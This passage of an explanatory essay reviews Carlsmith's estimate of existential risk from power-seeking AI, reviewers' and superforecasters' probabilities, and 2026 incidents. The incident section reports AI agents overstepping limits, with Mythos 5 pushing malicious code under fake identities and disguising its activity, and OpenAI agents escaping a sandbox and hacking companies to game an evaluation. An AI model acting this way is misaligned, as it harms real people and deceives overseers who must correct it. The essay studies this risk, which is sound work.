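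Still, Carlsmith thinks it would be too optimistic to rely on warnings. Recognizing a problem doesn't solve it, and penalties for lying, like penalties for power-seeking, may only teach a system not to get caught. Warnings may also become rarer as systems improve, because a more capable system can better predict what people will notice. Developers could then conclude that they had solved the problem, or that the earlier failures happened because the systems weren't intelligent enough. Some developers may also understand the warnings but carry on for profit or power, which would put pressure on others to follow.

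Carlsmith cites climate change as a case where warning was not enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at high levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote. He notes that harm from AI could be quicker and easier to trace to its source, which would make a response more likely. The hopeful precedents are also imperfect. Human cloning was easy to give up because few people stood to gain much from it, and countries that cut back on nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead. The owner of a very capable AI system would probably lose far more by giving it up.

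### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of the 10 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

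Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and Carlsmith's list of early signs includes both lying to people and unauthorized access. But the conditions were unusual, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behavior. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed.

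*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out whether the model had thought its targets were part of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in one replay, researchers paused the model just before it submitted the code and warned it of the risks, but it went ahead anyway. Anthropic suspects "momentum", in which the model takes its own earlier notes and actions as a sign that it has permission. If so, the model was only trying to finish its task, but it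 still ignored the limits on how it could do so.

People regained control within an hour of noticing the problem, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. Nobody was monitoring the exercise live, so it was a general security alarm that caught it. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left instructions that later agents found and used. These are crude forms of the concealment and coordination that could make stronger systems much harder to correct.

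Some failures took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four break-ins by Claude models during the company's own security tests. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January break-in, which it found only in August. This shows that developers can overlook a serious failure in their own records, but it isn't evidence that the model hid anything, because the search was incomplete.

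Both organizations changed their practices. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, which limit what a model can do in a test but don't change its objectives. Anthropic had already paused all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, Forkast reports. OpenAI went further after its agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on an evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These responses show that companies will accept some delay after a frightening failure, but they are much weaker evidence that a company would permanently give up a valuable system. OpenAI's restriction of Astra in August, for instance, mostly shifted work to its other models.

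### Proposals to slow down

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter was not a response to AISI's incident, which AISI had not yet disclosed. OpenAI endorsed the effort, but said only that the world will need to slow down "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

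Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to start sooner. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies (Amodei, 2026). It would also limit how fast AI systems can take over the work of improving AI, to guard against a rapid take-off, which would leave the least time for correction. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. But Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is the competitive pressure Carlsmith described, and it affects even a developer who takes the warnings seriously.

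Critics doubt that AI companies should design the rules. Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) argues that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. Karpf also responds to Amodei's comparison of independent monitoring to bank supervision, arguing that bank supervision works only because governments can impose serious penalties. Both critics were writing about the September essay. The November proposal partly answers Karpf, because a law could include such penalties, but it is still only an outline.

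The warning incidents of 2026 led to a faster response than the climate comparison might suggest. They came early, did limited damage and led some developers to call for limits on themselves. This is a reason to put the fourth premise somewhat below 65%, but only a small one while the limits remain mostly voluntary. The incidents provide less evidence about the fifth premise, because the agents that people stopped were not able to resist on a large scale.

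### Would disempowerment be a catastrophe?

Carlsmith assigns a 95% probability to the final premise, that permanent and unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and says he has not thought about it very much. The main objection is that the AI systems in control might create a good future, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent beings come to want the same things on the grounds that those things are objectively right.

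Carlsmith doubts that greater intelligence would lead AI systems to pursue good ends. If programmers build a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to try to win instead, or to reduce poverty, even if it learns what people mean by "good". Intelligent agents might also have strategic reasons to cooperate, but systems much more powerful than humans would have less need of human cooperation. He finds it harder to assess other grounds for optimism, such as the possibility that the systems might be conscious and happy or share some human values. A reader who thinks this likely has reason to give less than 95% to the premise that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

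The premise does not assume that humans have a right to rule over AI. Carlsmith thinks sophisticated systems may be moral patients, meaning their interests matter for their own sake. If so, training or confining them could wrong them, and they might have just claims to political rights. Sharing power with them may even be the right choice. But he wants humanity to make that choice deliberately, once it understands what is at stake, rather than have it forced by systems built before people knew how to treat them.

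## How did the report reach 5%, and why did its reviewers disagree?

Each of Carlsmith's six probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the probabilities up to any premise gives the chance that it and all the earlier ones come true by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
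| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures: misaligned power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: it grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

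Carlsmith asks readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". When he tried low-end and high-end estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Much of this instability comes from multiplying the premises' probabilities together, because somewhat more confidence in every premise greatly increases the total. A geometric average of about 61% per premise gives a total of 5.1%, while an average of about 86% gives 40%, about eight times as much.

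Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all the premises. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity. The total leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. He also has two doubts that are hard to quantify: specific visions of the future tend to be wrong, and most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

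Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises to see whether the number of steps was affecting the answer. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%. The 35% is lower than the earlier 40% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives, and without them fewer dangerous systems would look attractive to deploy. The close match only weakly supports the original figure, since he was already used to thinking in six premises.

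### From 5% to over 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10%, but he gave no reasons there and no new numbers for the premises. One possible reason appears in his exchange with Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares argues that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to finish off humanity. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to this and had been thinking about revising his number for disempowerment. If the other five numbers stayed the same, disempowerment would have to rise from 40% to about 78% for the total to reach 10%.

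In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had come to give less weight to his gut feeling that AI catastrophe was unlikely. New language models had surprised him at a gut level, even though he had expected such progress intellectually. He also pointed out that anyone who thinks their probability for something is more than 50% likely to double later should already hold a higher probability.

His 2021 numbers come close to that limit. They imply a 52% chance that the premises about timelines and incentives are both true. If both were now certain, the remaining four numbers would give 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%, nearly twice the original total.

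The other four numbers would change too, so this is not an updated forecast. Carlsmith chose them for systems that might arrive at any time before 2070, and he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems pursue. If APS systems arrive much sooner, researchers have less time to prepare, and more years remain before 2070 in which something can go wrong. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070. But experience with early systems could lower the later numbers if it shows that developers can correct those systems.

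### Twelve reviewers, twelve totals

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published the results in December 2021 as *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, along with some replies, and added Eli Lifland's review in 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in 2023. Ten reviewers gave their names and two stayed anonymous. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format.

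| Reviewer | Total by 2070 | Main objection to Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Over 77% | APS systems will come sooner, and society will handle them incompetently |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Useful warning shots may never come, and large failures will very probably end in disempowerment |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | The framing hides how hard it is to stop every developer |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | The balance between aligned and misaligned AIs needs more attention, as does people handing over power voluntarily |
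| Neel Nanda | 9% | Developers are less rational than the discussion of deployment assumes |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | People are more likely to avoid large failures |
| David Wallace | 2% | APS systems are further off, and building them probably requires understanding their goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Warning shots will lead people to prevent large failures |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Society can correct misaligned systems fairly easily |
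| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Instrumental convergence is doubtful, and selecting against power-seeking may be easy |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Under 0.001% | The framing neglects the links between misalignment and human misuse |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | The case for instrumental convergence is thin, and permanent disempowerment is very unlikely |

Seven of the twelve totals are below Carlsmith's 5%, and the median is just under 3%. Rohin Shah, who was not one of the twelve, reports in the Alignment Newsletter getting 3% before looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and later about 4%, after deciding that large failures were more likely than first assumed. Shah attributes the remaining difference from Carlsmith's 5% mainly to being more optimistic about possible remedies.

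Comparing a low, a middle and a high reviewer shows where the disagreement lies:

| Premise | Garfinkel | Tarsney | Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo ÷ Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 30% | 55% | 77% | 2.6 |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 15% | 50% | 75% | 5.0 |
| High-impact failures | 50% | 40% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Disempowerment | 30% | 50% | 95% | 3.2 |
| Catastrophe | 75% | 80% | 98% | 1.3 |
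| Product | 0.4% | 3.5% | 44% | about 108 |

Garfinkel, Kokotajlo and Tarsney hardly differ on incentives. Garfinkel and Kokotajlo disagree most about alignment difficulty, followed by disempowerment. Tarsney is closer to Kokotajlo on alignment, and those two disagree most about whether misaligned systems will do a trillion dollars of damage.

Thorstad's total depends almost entirely on two of his probabilities, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would have been about 0.7%, or 32,000 times as high. To put alignment difficulty at 0.1%, he must be nearly certain that safe systems won't be much harder to build than unsafe ones. His criticisms of instrumental convergence are reasons to doubt that alignment will be difficult, but they don't justify that much confidence.

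Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at about 2%, but for opposite reasons. Wallace put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at only 10%, but the chance of large failures at 95% if the earlier premises held. The engineer put these at 90% and 10%. If both had been certain of APS systems by 2070 and changed nothing else, Wallace's total would have risen to about 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%. Recent progress therefore matters far more for Wallace's estimate. It also weakens his reason for optimism, since developers have built capable agents without first understanding the agents' goals well.

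Some of the disagreement is about what the premises mean, so two reviewers could expect the same future and still give a premise different probabilities. Garfinkel, in his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found it hard to put a number on "disempowerment" because he wasn't sure which futures would count. He asked about the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where software emulations of human brains dominate. Carlsmith replied that it depends on whether the emulations count as human and on how deliberately people made the transition. He considers it an edge case if AI systems gain control through voluntary trades but most people would, on reflection, have rejected the outcome.

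### Would competition keep AI systems in check?

Aschenbrenner (2021), answering the same questionnaire, gave only 20% to disempowerment. He sees society as a collection of badly behaved agents that restrain one another. He describes China, for example, as misaligned and probably power-seeking, with a huge military and the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, yet other countries keep it in check. Likewise, he argues, people could use many other advanced AIs against a misaligned one. Governments could also block its supply of chips or destroy its data centers. In his view, disaster would require either a sudden leap in capability or many systems deceiving people together for years.

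Carlsmith answered that competition among AI systems protects humans only if humans remain competitive. Powerful systems that each try to maximize clicks on a different website might limit one another's power without leaving humans any control. Humans could also lose control without the systems conspiring, because if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

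Carlsmith agrees that people could stay competitive if they had aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones. Without those, he thinks cybersecurity, narrow AI tools and control over chips would probably help for a while, but less as the misaligned systems improved. Limiting the supply of chips is particularly weak because running a trained system takes far less computing power than training it. Aschenbrenner's case for optimism about correction is therefore strongest if developers can make at least some of the most capable systems safe.

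### Does multiplying premises make the total too low?

Soares thinks much of the difference between his total and Carlsmith's comes from the method. He worries that Carlsmith's 5% mostly reflects what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone breaks a claim into many steps, gives each a probability that sounds suitably uncertain, and multiplies them into a low total. At 50% per step, three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two.

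If each number is the probability of a premise given all the earlier ones, multiplying them gives the correct result however many premises there are. But people may underestimate how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises came true. Soares argues that if the first few surprising steps happen, some cause probably makes the later ones likely too. He thinks the forecaster Nate Silver missed such a cause when using a series of stages to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination.

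Soares found the same effect in his own estimates. For the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version he quickly chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. A commenter on Carlsmith's post also pointed out that someone who feels obliged to leave 1% of doubt on every premise can lower the total by about a tenth just by adding ten trivial premises.

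Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. His example is the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Reducing such a claim to one or two steps hides how unlikely it is. If a common cause links the premises, such as a fast take-off or general incompetence in society, he thinks people should state it and give it its own probability. But he sees little reason for the technical difficulty of alignment to depend on when APS systems arrive or how well society responds.

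Two reviewers provide some evidence that the method lowers totals. Garfinkel was surprised that his numbers multiplied to only 0.4%, because he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He accepted that the format might have biased the result downward, and Carlsmith agreed. Kokotajlo's numbers multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%, partly to correct for this fallacy. However, the effect explains little of their disagreement, since using 2% for Garfinkel and 65% for Kokotajlo still leaves them more than a factor of 30 apart.

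### Is catastrophe or safety the default?

Soares also objects to treating catastrophe as something that needs many steps while survival needs only one of them to fail. Carlsmith had restated his argument in positive terms, asking at each step how likely things were to go well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But the structure was unchanged, since a single favorable answer was still enough. Soares reverses it with an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would then give a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares doesn't present these numbers as his own estimates, but uses them to show that the choice of structure can favor either conclusion.

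Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. For instance, people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. By contrast, almost any story of a power-seeking catastrophe involves enormous damage and the loss of human control. This is a good defense of the later premises but a weaker one of the premise that alignment is difficult, because developers might fail to make systems safe even if doing so were easy. Carlsmith acknowledged this possibility but doubted that such cases account for most of the risk.

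Lifland had a similar complaint about the framing. Players of strategy board games often think about "win conditions", positions from which they are confident of winning. Lifland thinks people should likewise ask how humanity could reach a position in which nobody will deploy an AI system that disempowers it. Carlsmith's premises instead encourage readers to ask whether particular systems will cause a disaster, which makes it easy to overlook how many developers must be stopped. If each new developer could cause the catastrophe, very high probabilities of it may be reasonable even though they feel overconfident.

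Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a position matters, but thought a full account of "winning" would have to cover human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that one could still ask which situations would be stable enough to avoid the obvious catastrophes. This narrower question fits Carlsmith's subject, because he also expects the least cautious developers to cause much of the danger.

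### The superforecasters

Carlsmith later got a larger set of estimates from 21 superforecasters, people whose past predictions had been unusually accurate. The company Good Judgment recruited them with money from Open Philanthropy. They answered nearly the same questions as the earlier reviewers, plus one asking whether the product of their probabilities differed from the probability they would have given directly. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters also added estimates. A final round of updates followed in May 2023.

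| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecaster median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, for which their medians multiply to 42% and his estimates to 21%. They were far more optimistic about the last three, for which their medians multiply to 0.5% and his estimates to about 25%. All six of their medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the total probability they estimated directly. This might be another sign of the multiple stage fallacy, but it is weak evidence, because a group's medians for the individual premises need not multiply to its median for the total.

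The superforecasters also answered questions outside Carlsmith's framework. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The 6% is higher than the 1% partly because it runs to a later date and assumes that AGI arrives.

In October 2023 Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters' results had made him somewhat more skeptical of his own view but had not moved him far toward theirs. He gave no new overall probability. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers, and the superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him. He was also unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He saw less reason to defer to them on the catastrophe premise, because the value of a future run by AI is largely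 an ethical question.

A similar divide appeared in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a separate project that Hadshar describes. Over several months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and discussed them. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, and the experts put it at 12%.

Both groups in the tournament underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, in about 2035, and the experts expected it in about 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

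That mistake is a reason to trust superforecasters less on timelines, but it does not explain the low total in Good Judgment's exercise. Even if the first three premises were certain, the superforecasters' median estimates for the remaining premises would give a total of only 0.5%.
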